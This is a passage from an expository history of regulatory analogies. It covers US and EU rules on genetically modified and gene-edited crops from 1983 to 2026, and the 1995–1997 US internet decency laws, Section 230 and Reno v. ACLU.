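At the House Committee on Science and Technology's September hearing on ethics, Marc Lappé of California's health department compared gene splicing to experiments on human subjects to raise issues that containment left out. Earlier reformers had protected individuals by requiring their consent. Lappé argued that gene splicing exposed whole communities, which cannot consent the way a patient does. The comparison points toward public participation in decisions about research, as in Cambridge, and toward a right to refuse some uses. The study commission in the 1978 bill would have taken up part of this agenda. After the bill died, that work fell to a presidential ethics commission, which published *Splicing Life* (1982) on the social and ethical issues of genetic engineering with human beings. A 1986 federal framework left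 the products themselves to existing agencies.

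## Genetically modified crops and foods since 1983

The NIH Guidelines set rules for keeping altered microbes inside a laboratory, but by 1983 some researchers wanted to spray them on fields. Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on *Pseudomonas syringae*, a common leaf bacterium with a protein that helps ice crystals form. He deleted the gene for the protein and hoped that the resulting "ice-minus" strain would crowd out the ordinary one and protect crops from light frosts. *Biotechnology Released From the Lab* (McChesney and Adler, 1983) reported that ice formed at a temperature nine degrees lower with the new strain than with the ordinary one, and that American farmers were losing up to $1 billion worth of crops a year to frost.

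The bacteria would be useful only if they survived and multiplied outdoors, so containment couldn't be the remedy this time. Officials and legislators needed a different analogy.

### Kudzu, maize and toxic chemicals

Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on 22 June 1983, *Environmental implications of genetic engineering* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1983). In February 1984 staff of the investigations subcommittee, which Albert Gore of Tennessee chaired, issued a report. According to *Watch on human experiments* (Budiansky, 1984), the staff doubted that NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had the knowledge or administrative means to review many company proposals.

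Ecologists compared engineered organisms with species that people had carried to new places. The familiar examples were the starling, the gypsy moth, chestnut blight and kudzu, a vine that Americans planted in the Southeast to stop erosion and then couldn't control. An acting assistant administrator at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whom McChesney and Adler quote, said "we have no clue at this time whether similar events are probable" with engineered microbes.

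The ecologist Regal had helped to develop the comparison between engineered organisms and exotic species, building on a study that the EPA had sponsored. In *The true meaning of 'exotic species'* (1993), Regal used it to predict that most engineered organisms would fail to establish themselves in the wild. About 90 per cent of those that succeeded would do no harm, and most of the rest would cause only subtle problems, but a few could cause enormous and expensive ones. Regal's remedy was to review each release beforehand, based on the organism's biology. Regal likened this to medicine, where most aches are harmless but a doctor may have to examine the patient to be certain.

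Many molecular biologists preferred to compare engineered organisms with maize and yoghurt cultures. Maize holds its seeds on the cob and can't spread without farmers, and these biologists expected genetic engineering to weaken other organisms in a similar way. Because of such reasoning, officials at NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were moving in the early 1980s towards lifting controls on all genetic engineering that didn't involve pathogens. Regal accepted the comparison for maize, but thought a vigorous pasture grass with new defences against insects and viruses might become a nasty weed.

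A better objection to the invasive species comparison appeared in a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which said that an engineered organism brings between 1 and 10 new genes into a habitat, while an exotic species brings thousands. Regal replied that a single trait might be enough, and that many biologists blamed the European carp's spread in America on its unusual tolerance for water with little oxygen. His reply shows that one gene could matter but not how often it would, and he admitted that experts disagreed about such cases. African tilapia, for example, may thrive in Florida because they tolerate warm, stagnant water, or because they breed all year.

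Lawyers had a practical reason to compare genetically modified organisms with toxic chemicals, because Congress had recently passed laws on toxic chemicals. McChesney and Adler thought the country's experience with chemical waste was a reason for caution, although chemicals don't breed, migrate or evolve. They wanted experts to assess each release in advance and officials to have the power to block it. They concluded that existing statutes could provide most of this if the agencies coordinated their work and someone filled the gaps.

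Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed genetic engineering, sued to stop Lindow's field test. A federal judge halted it in May 1984 because NIH hadn't properly studied the environmental effects. The EPA later approved a very similar test by a California company, Advanced Genetic Sciences. In early 1986 the public learned that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof. The science committee held another hearing, *Ice-minus* (1986), on the EPA's review, and the agency suspended the permit. The company sprayed the bacteria on a strawberry field in April 1987.

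### The Coordinated Framework

Congress didn't write a new law for these releases. In the spring of 1984, the Reagan administration formed a working group of agencies, whose work led to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). The group concluded that existing laws would mostly be adequate, with some extra requirements for microbes. It argued that those laws could protect the public sooner than new legislation, and that no single statute would suit products as different as vaccines, cheese and pesticides. It described the new methods as "an extension of traditional manipulations" and added that farmers and scientists had introduced new organisms for decades, usually without harm.

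Regal credits the invasive species comparison with shaping American policy. The Framework shows some sign of this, since it required closer review for microbes that combined genes from different genera, which are the ones most likely to be new to a place. But most of the Framework's argument rests on a comparison with ordinary breeding.

That comparison also suited an administration that wanted the industry to grow. In its announcement, the White House predicted that biotechnology would become "a major industrial force" (Reagan Library 1986). The industry still wanted some regulation. One member of NIH's advisory committee, whom Regal quotes, complained that the committee served mainly "to protect Harvard from the Cambridge City Council" and the company Genentech from California's legislature. Political interests probably explain why the administration avoided a new statute, but the comparison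 with ordinary breeding better explains why it assigned each product to the agency that already handled its conventional equivalent.

Each legal category then brought its own requirements. The EPA treated an engineered microbe for industrial use as a chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A company had to notify the agency before making a "new" chemical, and a microbe with genes from different genera counted as new.

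The Agriculture Department relied on its power over plant pests (organisms that injure plants). It required a permit to move or release any engineered organism that contained genetic material from a pest. In the 1980s this covered most engineered plants, because researchers usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. But the rule's coverage depended on the researcher's tools, so in 2011 the department decided that it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass from Scotts, which had used a "gene gun" to insert DNA that came from no pest.

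Some crops make their own insecticide, using a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Farmers were already spraying that bacterium on their fields, and the EPA already regulated it as a pesticide, so the agency proposed to regulate the toxin inside the plant as well. The comparison was sound, but growers and many scientists disliked the word "pesticide" being applied to food plants. Two subcommittees of the House Committee on Agriculture examined the plan in *Review the Environmental Protection Agency's Proposed Rule on Plant Pesticides* (1999). In 2001 the EPA kept the regulation but renamed the products "plant-incorporated protectants".

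The FDA announced in 1992 that it would judge food from engineered plants by its characteristics, like any other food. Developers could consult the agency before selling a product but didn't have to, and they needed a special label only if the food itself differed in some important way, for example by containing a new allergen.

Genetically modified animals got far stricter treatment. In 2009 the FDA explained that DNA inserted into an animal was a new animal drug, because the legal definition of a drug includes articles intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. AquaBounty, the developer of a fast-growing salmon, therefore had to prove that the inserted DNA was safe and made the fish grow faster. The FDA approved the salmon in 2015, about twenty years after the company first approached it. Drug law was less suited to addressing the main ecological worry, the escape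 of salmon into the sea, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the agency hadn't adequately considered it.

### Product against process

American officials described their approach as product-based regulation, in which rules apply because of what a thing is and does. Under process-based regulation, rules apply because of how it was made.

Supporters of the product-based approach argue that two plants with the same DNA pose the same risk, however they were made. In the late 1980s a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that engineered organisms were fundamentally no different from the products of conventional crossbreeding. The committee still recommended a "suicide gene" for some potentially risky microbes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Genetically Engineered Organisms Not Dangerous, Science Panel Finds* reported. Supporters also point to mutation breeding. Since the first half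 of the twentieth century, breeders have used radiation or chemicals to alter the DNA of seeds at random, then kept the useful plants. Those plants went on sale without the reviews that engineered ones later faced.

Defenders of the process-based approach reply that regulators don't know in advance which products are dangerous. A new method can combine genes that have never been together before, so its use is a practical sign of which products to examine. Officials can still judge each regulated organism by what it does. Many buyers also care how their food was produced, for religious, environmental or economic reasons, and testing the final product can't address those concerns.

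The European Community adopted the process-based approach in 1990, in two directives on laboratory use and deliberate release. The release directive was based on the argument that living organisms could reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects, similar to the one ecologists made about invasive species. Anyone who wanted to release a genetically modified organism (GMO) needed consent first. The European Commission's environment department led the drafting, while in Washington the agencies that regulated farming, food and medicine did much of the work. This probably contributed to the difference between the European and American approaches.

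In 2001 the EU replaced its directive on the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The new directive defined a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that "does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". It limited consents to ten years, required monitoring after sale and exempted organisms produced by mutation breeding. Two regulations on authorisation, traceability and labelling followed in 2003. They required a label on oil from modified soybeans even if no modified DNA remained in it.

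By the time the first large shipments of American modified soybeans reached Europe in autumn 1996, the dispute concerned trust as much as biology. That March, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. People who compared the soybeans to British beef had little reason to trust regulators, and labels at least let them refuse the soybeans. From the late 1990s several European governments blocked new approvals, and in 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had unduly delayed approvals, but it didn't require Europe to stop regulating products by how they were made.

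### The mushroom and the apple

The American system was less product-based than its supporters suggested. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, used CRISPR to make a white button mushroom that browned more slowly. CRISPR is a gene-editing method in which a guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a chosen point in the DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses a few letters of the genetic code. Yang cut a gene for an enzyme that causes browning, and the loss of a few letters disabled the gene. None of the foreign DNA he had used for the editing remained in the mushroom.

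Yang asked the Agriculture Department in late 2015 whether he needed a permit. In April 2016 the department found that the mushroom contained no genetic material from a plant pest and wasn't likely to be one, so the department's rules didn't apply. The mushroom didn't need the EPA's approval because it made no pesticide. The general law on food safety still applied, and Yang could consult the FDA voluntarily.

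A Canadian company, Okanagan Specialty Fruits, had already made an apple that resisted browning by suppressing the same family of enzymes. The company had inserted DNA with *Agrobacterium*, which made the apple a regulated article. It petitioned the department in 2010 and waited until February 2015 for permission to grow the trees freely, while Yang had his answer in about six months. A rule based only on traits would have treated the two products much more alike, because their new traits were essentially the same.

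### Labels in America and gene editing in Europe

Congress finally passed a general law on modified food in 2016 because of a Vermont labelling law that took effect on 1 July. Food companies had long fought labels, but to avoid different rules in each state, they asked Congress for a single national standard. The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard became law on 29 July and displaced state labelling laws. Scientists had also wanted federal preemption in 1977 to avoid rules that varied by state.

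The 2016 US law on genetically modified food requires a disclosure, which companies can make with text, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Congress acted that summer because of commercial pressure. The law covers genetic changes made with recombinant DNA techniques in the laboratory, if the change "could not otherwise be obtained through conventional breeding or found in nature". Because of this comparison with conventional breeding, many gene-edited foods need no disclosure.

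In Europe the same comparison failed in court. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, argued that herbicide-tolerant crops from new mutation methods should count as GMOs. On 25 July 2018 the European Court of Justice agreed. The court read the exemption for mutation breeding as covering only methods with a long safety record, and thought the newer ones might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes. The ruling didn't depend on evidence of harm. The court classified gene editing by its age, so gene-edited crops became subject to the rules on authorisation, traceability and labelling.

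The United States moved the other way in 2020, when the Agriculture Department stopped using pest DNA as its main trigger for regulation. It exempted plants with certain single changes that a breeder could have produced, such as a deletion of any length, and would examine other plants for new traits that might create a pest risk. The department cited its decades of experience with engineered crops, which was a kind of new evidence. But on 2 December 2024 a federal judge in California annulled the rule, and the older rules came back. The judge found that the department hadn't adequately justified the exemptions or its failure to use a separate power over noxious weeds. The decision concerned the department's reasoning and didn't settle whether edited plants are equivalent to conventionally bred ones.

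England could revise its law because Britain had left the European Union. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 removed plants and vertebrate animals from the GMO rules if traditional breeding could have produced the same changes. Regulations that took effect in November 2025 implemented the Act for plants only. Developers must obtain "precision bred" status and, for food, a separate authorisation, but shops don't have to label the products. Ministers had presented the reform as a benefit of leaving the Union, so politics explains its timing.

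The choice of words still depends on the setting. *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), from the British environment department, Defra, describes new genomic techniques as "modern precision breeding methods for generating genetically modified plants". The memorandum concerns European law within the scope of the Windsor Framework, under which some European rules apply in Northern Ireland. In England, Defra had argued that many of those plants should not be treated as GMOs.

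### The European law of 2026

After the 2018 ruling, the European Union's member governments asked the Commission for a study. The Commission reported in 2021 that the GMO laws no longer suited some gene-edited plants, and it proposed a new law in July 2023. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, adopted the law on 17 June 2026 as *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026).

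The regulation covers plants with targeted mutations or with genes from species that breeders could already cross with them. Category 1 plants could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the GMO laws no longer apply to them. Lawmakers expressed this comparison as numerical limits. A targeted mutation may replace or insert no more than 20 letters of DNA, or delete any number, with at most three such changes in each protein-coding sequence. The whole plant may have no more than 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes, so a plant with more sets may have more. All other plants under the regulation are in category 2 and still need authorisation, traceability and labels.

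Some of the rules don't follow from the comparison with conventional breeding. At Parliament's request, lawmakers excluded from category 1 any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide. The regulation's stated reason is that careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can create resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". That reason applies equally to conventionally bred plants with the same tolerance, yet the exclusion doesn't cover them. Category 1 seed must carry a label, although the food grown from it need not, and organic farmers may not use category 1 plants until lawmakers have considered the question further. These provisions are better explained as concessions to organic farmers and to people who feared heavier herbicide use.

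New evidence contributed to the reform. European laboratories reported in 2023 that no test could tell an edited plant from a conventionally bred one with the same DNA sequence, which made the old law very hard to enforce, particularly on imports. The metaphors had also changed. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, recall that Jennifer Doudna, one of the scientists behind CRISPR, compared it to a surgical scalpel, while others have likened older gene transfer to a blacksmith's hammer. But a precise change can still be harmful, and the regulation relies instead on the edited plants' resemblance to conventional ones.

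Competition was the other main argument. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) promised that farmers would depend less on imports and become more competitive. According to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the law, while EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reported a complaint that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Economic pressure probably explains why governments wanted a reform, and the comparison with conventional breeding determined which plants it would exempt.

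The two systems still treat the same organisms differently:

| Organism | United States, under the rules restored in 2024 | European Union, from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Maize with a bacterial gene for an insecticide | Plant-pest review if made with pest DNA; EPA approval as a pesticide; disclosure on many foods | Authorisation, traceability and labels |
| Wheat from radiation breeding | No special approval | Exempt from the GMO rules |
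| Wheat with one small edited deletion and no foreign DNA | Usually outside the plant-pest rule | Category 1 if it meets the criteria; label on seed only |
| Yang's mushroom | Outside the plant-pest rule | Authorisation, traceability and labels |

The mushroom is at a disadvantage in Europe because the 2026 regulation excludes fungi, microorganisms and animals on the ground that scientists know less about them.

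The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but according to the European Commission it applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, even plants that will qualify for category 1 remain under the old GMO rules. The Commission still has to specify what information developers must submit to prove that a plant is equivalent to a conventional one. It asked the public for evidence on this between 31 August and 28 September 2026, and scheduled a conference for 3 December on carrying out the law.

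## Indecency and liability on the internet, 1995 to 1997

American officials regulated genetically modified crops under existing laws, but for the internet Congress extended an old law and wrote a new one, both in the same title of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act extended a law on obscene telephone calls to cover computers and made it a crime to send indecent material to children. It also gave online services an immunity that no newspaper, bookshop or telephone company had in quite that form. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in 1997, but the immunity, Section 230, is still law.

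In 1995 many Americans who went online at home used a subscription service such as CompuServe, Prodigy or America Online. They dialled in over a telephone line to read news, send email and post messages on public bulletin boards. The services were beginning to connect customers to the wider internet, including its thousands of newsgroups, where anyone could post and each message spread from computer to computer. The telecommunications bill mostly concerned competition among telephone and cable companies, and the internet was a side issue.

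### A telephone law for computers

Section 223 of the Communications Act had made obscene and harassing telephone calls a crime since 1968. Congress later added rules on "dial-a-porn", sexual messages that callers paid to hear. On 14 June 1995 Senators James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, and Dan Coats, an Indiana Republican, proposed extending the section to computers. Their amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (1995), added the phrase "telecommunications device" to the section. It kept the offence of making someone's telephone ring repeatedly, a few lines away from the new rules on digital images.

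The amendment made it a crime to send obscene material, to send indecent material to anyone under 18, or to send either with intent to annoy or harass. Offenders faced up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. The distinction between obscenity and indecency mattered because the Constitution doesn't protect obscenity, while adults have a right to see material that is merely indecent.

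Exon said the "heart and soul" of the proposal was that the laws on telephone calls and mail should also apply to computers. Coats argued that the Senate had already settled the matter in 1989, when it voted 96 to 4 for the dial-a-porn rules, and that only the way the material reached the home had changed.

The amendment also took its defences from the telephone law. Dial-a-porn companies could avoid prosecution by requiring a credit card or an access code, and the amendment let online speakers rely on the same methods until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote rules for computers. Companies that only connected people to the network were exempt, and Exon likened them to mailmen. Although the amendment borrowed the telephone law's crimes, it stated that nothing in its defences made information services common carriers, so it did not give them a telephone company's duty to serve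 everyone.

Lobbying explains the exemption for these "mailmen" better than the comparison does. James Gleick, in a New York Times Magazine article that an opponent put in the Record, reported that Exon and his allies had added such defences after pressure from the large online services. Patrick Trueman, a former head of the Justice Department's child exploitation and obscenity office, wrote that Exon's chief aide on the bill had admitted giving in to the companies. Dornan (1996) reprinted Trueman's article for the House in *Fighting Pornography on the Internet*. Exon compared computers to telephones both before and after that pressure, so the comparison can't account for the change.

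Exon and Coats used other comparisons to convey the danger. Exon asked senators to imagine someone pinning lewd photographs to lampposts, and Coats spoke of putting a porn shop in a child's bedroom. These comparisons probably won votes, but nobody based a provision on them. Exon also kept a blue folder of pictures from the internet at his desk and invited colleagues to look.

Committee jurisdiction probably helped the telephone comparison. Exon's bill went through the Commerce Committee, which oversees the Communications Act. Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, who sat on the Judiciary Committee, had a rival bill to amend the criminal code instead. Grassley (1995), in *Cyberporn*, told the Senate that 83.5 per cent of 900,000 images on the internet were pornographic, citing a Carnegie Mellon University study. He had combined two figures. Most of the 900,000 items came from private adult bulletin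 boards that charged for access, and the 83.5 per cent described images in a small set of newsgroups. Other researchers soon discredited much of the study, but it had already been on the cover of Time.

Opponents pointed out that a telephone call normally goes to one person. The telephone law's defences depended on a seller who could check each customer. A company selling recorded messages could ask for a credit card before playing one, but someone posting to a newsgroup did not know who would read the message. Senator Joseph Biden of Delaware argued that any public message might reach a child, so a ban on sending indecent material to children would in practice apply to everyone.

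Russell Feingold of Wisconsin thought that computer networks had little in common with telephones or broadcasting, and that much of what they carried resembled print. He warned that someone who put *Lady Chatterley's Lover* online could face prison if a minor might read it, although any library could lend the book. He explained that the Supreme Court had allowed more control over broadcasting because frequencies were scarce and listeners could come across offensive material by accident, while internet users usually had to search for material. He conceded that unwanted material was probably harder to avoid online than in print.

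Patrick Leahy of Vermont proposed that the Justice Department first study the criminal laws and the software that parents could use, and report within 150 days. He brought a petition with 35,000 signatures. The department supported a study, partly because it thought Exon's defences would let a service knowingly profit from obscenity and still escape prosecution. It also warned that the dial-a-porn law had survived in court only after nearly ten years of litigation, and that amending it might start that again.

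Exon, who came from a state devoted to college football, accused Leahy of punting. The Senate adopted the amendment by 84 votes to 16.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

Courts in New York had already ruled on what an online service resembled, with opposite results. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the makers of an electronic gossip newsletter sued CompuServe over remarks in a rival newsletter, Rumorville. A contractor ran the forum where Rumorville appeared, and CompuServe didn't review the newsletter before subscribers could read it. The federal judge compared the service to a library, a bookshop and a newsstand, and treated it as a distributor. The plaintiffs lost because they had no evidence that CompuServe knew or had reason to know about the remarks.

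The rule for distributors protects readers as well as booksellers. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reasoned that booksellers who could go to prison for any obscene book on their shelves would stock only the books they had inspected, leaving the public with fewer lawful books to buy. A publisher chooses each item and can check it, so the law holds a newspaper responsible even for a libel in a reader's letter.

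In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued for $200 million. Prodigy had advertised itself as a service for families and publicly compared its standards to those of a responsible newspaper. It published rules on content, screened postings for offensive words and let its board leaders delete messages. On 24 May 1995 a state trial judge ruled that these choices made Prodigy a publisher. The judge agreed that bulletin boards generally resembled bookshops and libraries, but thought Prodigy had given up that status by controlling its boards.

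Prodigy had therefore supplied the newspaper comparison that the judge used against it. The comparison was weak, however, because a newspaper editor selects what to print, while Prodigy removed a little of what other people had already written. Software that catches swear words can't detect a false claim about a bank. Stratton Oakmont's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the anonymous user's accusations had some basis.

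The ruling left online services two ways to avoid liability. They could remove nothing, as CompuServe had in effect done, or check every message, which Prodigy said it couldn't do with more than 60,000 a day. Senators noticed the problem before the House did. In an exchange printed with the June debate, Coats asked whether a company that removed indecent material might become liable as a publisher, as Prodigy had. Exon agreed that the amendment's protection for good-faith screening was meant to prevent this.

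### Cox and Wyden in the House

On 4 August 1995, Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, offered a different solution as an amendment to the House telecommunications bill. According to the Congressional Record (1995), nobody claimed the time set aside for opponents, so Wyden used it to speak in favour.

Cox said the internet was "an absolutely brand-new technology", not telephones, television, radio or cable. This was an argument against giving the FCC authority over it, since the FCC regulated everything on that list. He then described the internet as a computer library with some things "in the bookstore" that children shouldn't see, which suggested it would hold a vast range of material.

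Cox called the result of the two New York cases "backward" because the company that had tried to keep obscenity away from children faced the greater liability. He wanted services to help parents control what came through "the front door of our house". That comparison made control the parents' job, and Wyden brought filtering software to the floor to show that parents could already buy tools for it. He said the Senate's plan would need a "Federal Internet censorship army" and would still fail, because the internet operated worldwide.

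Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said Exon's approach was like making the mailman liable for the contents of a plain brown envelope. Exon had used the same comparison in June to defend his bill, which exempted companies that merely provided a connection. Lofgren's criticism was therefore unfair to the version the Senate had passed, at least as it applied to those companies. It had more force for a service that ran its own bulletin boards. Such a service did more than deliver mail, and it would have to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions.

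Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, argued that a service couldn't edit everything it received, because that might be thousands of pages a day from all kinds of sources, far more than a daily newspaper. This was a good objection to treating Prodigy as a publisher, but a weaker one to holding it responsible for a message that someone had specifically complained about.

One telephone comparison did come up in the House. Pat Danner of Missouri noted that telephone companies listed long-distance calls on the bill, and suggested itemized bills to show parents what their children had been looking at. Wyden promised to raise the idea with companies, but the amendment didn't include it.

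Edward Markey of Massachusetts supported the amendment but had doubts about its ban on FCC regulation. He said that telephone and cable services might one day merge with the internet, and that Congress should keep its options open. Cox replied that regulation would slow the technology, and that companies needed freedom to set prices to prevent the network from becoming overcrowded. The House adopted the amendment by 420 votes to 4.

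### What became law

House and Senate negotiators kept both approaches. Exon's crimes and the Cox-Wyden immunity became parts of the title called the Communications Decency Act, and President Bill Clinton signed the whole Telecommunications Act on 8 February 1996. The negotiators retained most of the House wording on immunity but removed the ban on FCC regulation:

| Subject | House text, August 1995 | Section 230 as enacted |
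|---|---|---|
| Other people's words | A service or user isn't the publisher or speaker of information that a content provider supplies | The same, with "another" content provider |
| Removing material | No liability for removing, in good faith, material the service considers objectionable | The same |
| Filters | No liability for supplying blocking tools | The same, and makers of such software count as protected services |
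| FCC | No authority over "content or any other regulation" of the internet | No such ban |
| State law | States may enforce laws consistent with the section | The same, with an express bar on inconsistent state claims |
| Exceptions | Federal criminal law and intellectual property law | The same, plus laws on the privacy of communications |

The *Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act*, which Cox and Wyden introduced in the House in June, would have denied the FCC power over "economic or content regulation" of the internet. The floor version extended the ban to any regulation. Congress then dropped the ban and kept only a statement of policy in favour of a free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Whether the FCC could regulate companies that sold internet access therefore depended on other parts of the 1996 Act, and the answer changed several times.

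The rule on removal lets a service delete a message without facing a suit from the person who wrote it. Under the rule on other people's words, a service isn't liable as a publisher for the messages it leaves up. The heading, "'Good Samaritan' blocking and screening", took its name from state laws that protect passers-by who help at an accident. But the rule on other people's words protects a service that removes nothing as fully as one that tries hard to screen. This was broader than Cox's stated purpose, which was to protect companies that took steps to screen.

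Under the two rules, a service, like a telephone company, usually isn't liable for what it carries, but it can refuse to carry anything it dislikes, as a newspaper can. No existing category offered both. Trueman complained in February 1996 that Congress was giving access providers the benefits of common carriers and none of the burdens. He was discussing their exemption from the criminal provisions, but his complaint also applied to Section 230.

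### Liability after notice

Congress could have followed the bookshop comparison and classed every online service as a distributor, as CompuServe had been, whether or not it screened. A service would then have been liable for a libel only if it left it up after learning of it, and screening would no longer have made a service liable as a publisher, as it had Prodigy. The House text contained the word "publisher" but not "distributor", and nobody in the short floor debate discussed what should happen after a complaint.

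In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected a service even when it knew about a harmful message. After the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user had advertised T-shirts that joked about the attack and given the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and complained to America Online, but more advertisements appeared. The court held that a distributor was one kind of publisher, so Section 230 barred his claim. It reasoned that if complaints could make services liable, they would receive huge numbers of them and would find it safer to delete a message than to investigate. Other courts followed this reading for many years.

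The court made a serious practical argument that, without immunity, anyone could silence a critic by threatening to sue the service. But Zeran had no one to sue, because whoever wrote the advertisements remained unknown. Congress could have avoided both complete immunity and deletion on demand by requiring services to act only on a detailed complaint or a court order.

Congress treated copyright differently. Section 230 doesn't affect intellectual property law, and in 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act gave services that host users' material immunity only if they promptly remove infringing material once the owner sends a proper notice. The bookshop comparison and Goodlatte's point about volume don't explain the difference, because the online services and the volume of messages were the same in both cases. Interests and committee power explain it better. Film studios and record companies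 could organize to demand a remedy, unlike people who might one day be defamed. In June 1995 Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, which was responsible for copyright, had asked Exon to confirm that the decency provisions would set no precedent for copyright law.

Negotiators rejected one proposal that based liability on knowledge. Henry Hyde, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wanted to punish anyone, including access providers, who knowingly distributed obscene material or made pornography available to children. Trueman argued that such a rule would work because CompuServe had recently blocked more than 200 sexually explicit sites after a German prosecutor objected. But CompuServe had blocked the sites for its American customers too, which showed the risk of Hyde's approach. Rick White of Washington State, whose district included Microsoft's headquarters, defeated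 the proposal with the support of some conservative family groups.

Congress had favoured filters, parental control and immunity for services, and prison for people who sent indecent material to children. It dropped liability after notice, itemized bills, the common carrier's duty to serve and the FCC's power over content. It began to narrow Section 230 in 2018, after many members came to regret its breadth.

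### Reno v. ACLU

The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups immediately challenged the indecency provisions, but not Section 230. A panel of three federal judges in Philadelphia blocked enforcement in June 1996, and the government appealed. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, decided on 26 June 1997, the Supreme Court (1997) held that the bans on sending indecent material to minors, and on displaying "patently offensive" material where minors could see it, violated the First Amendment. The Court left the ban on obscenity in place. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for seven of the nine justices.

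The government relied on three comparisons, each based on a precedent. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court let the state punish a shopkeeper for selling a sexual magazine to a 16-year-old. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), it let the FCC reprimand a radio station for broadcasting a comedian's swearing in the afternoon. In *Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), it let a city keep adult cinemas away from homes and schools.

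Stevens rejected the comparison with the shop because the New York law applied only to sales, and parents could still buy the magazines for their children. The law also covered only material without social value for minors. The 1996 Act had none of these limits, so a parent who emailed their 17-year-old about birth control might have broken it.

Radio was the most important comparison because the Court gave broadcasters less protection than other speakers. Stevens noted that the FCC's order had concerned the time of day, not a complete ban, and had carried no criminal penalty. The reasons for treating broadcasters differently also did not apply to the internet. Anyone with a telephone line could speak online, so there was no shortage of frequencies, and the government had no history of supervising the internet. Users seldom came across sexual material by accident, since they had to take several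 steps to reach it. Feingold had made a similar argument in the Senate two years earlier and lost.

The cinema comparison failed because the city had been concerned with side effects such as crime and falling property values, while Congress objected to the words and pictures themselves. The Act also applied to the whole internet instead of one part of a town.

Exon's original comparison to the telephone helped defeat the law. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Court had struck down a complete ban on indecent commercial telephone messages, partly because a caller has to choose to dial. Supporters of the amendment had treated the later, narrower dial-a-porn rules as proof that their approach was constitutional. But those rules worked because companies could check a customer's age. Stevens found that most people who spoke online had no affordable way to check ages, and that requiring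 a credit card would shut out non-commercial speakers.

Stevens instead compared the web to a vast library and a sprawling shopping mall, and wrote that an ordinary person could become a town crier or a pamphleteer. Before the ruling, Wallace and Green (1997) had urged the Court in *Bridging the Analogy Gap* to choose the right analogy, and argued that the printing press was the closest. Stevens didn't formally adopt any analogy, but he found no reason in earlier cases to give the internet less protection than the press, so the result was much the same as if he had adopted theirs.

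Congress then revised its comparisons. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 was closer to the law in *Ginsberg*, since it covered only commercial websites and material harmful to minors. Courts blocked it too, and it never took effect. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 required schools and public libraries that accepted certain federal money to install filters, which Wyden had earlier recommended to parents. The Supreme Court upheld the library rules in 2003, and four justices compared filtering to a librarian's choice of books.

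Mauger (2014) argues in *Framing the Policy Debate* that legislators repeatedly treated such technical measures as neutral tools and overlooked their effects on free speech. Exon's staff acknowledged that he had no direct experience of the internet, which supports Mauger's point. But ignorance doesn't fully explain the vote, because 84 senators voted for the amendment after Feingold and Biden had explained its main constitutional defect on the Senate floor. Few politicians would have wanted to defend a vote against protecting children from pornography.

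### Superhighway and cyberspace

The "information superhighway" was the most popular image of the period, but it had little effect on the law. Vice President Al Gore, whose father had sponsored the interstate highway system in the Senate, used the phrase to win support for fast national networks. In *From Vice President Al Gore’s remarks to The Superhighway Summit at UCLA*, Gore (1994) said he had coined it 15 years earlier. By 1994 he was using it to promote competition among private companies, although the federal government had paid for most of the interstates. *Metaphors Reflecting and Shaping the Reality of the Internet* suggests that the image caught on because everyone knew what driving on a highway was like.

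A highway can suggest public funding, tolls, speed limits or rules against littering, and politicians could choose whichever suited them. Exon chose littering and said the information superhighway needed laws like those against "dumping garbage on the interstate". Leahy ridiculed the image in a December 1995 speech printed in the Congressional Record (1995). A computer magazine had published an April Fool's article about a bill, supposedly Leahy's, to ban drunk driving on the information superhighway. Some readers believed it and called his office to complain.

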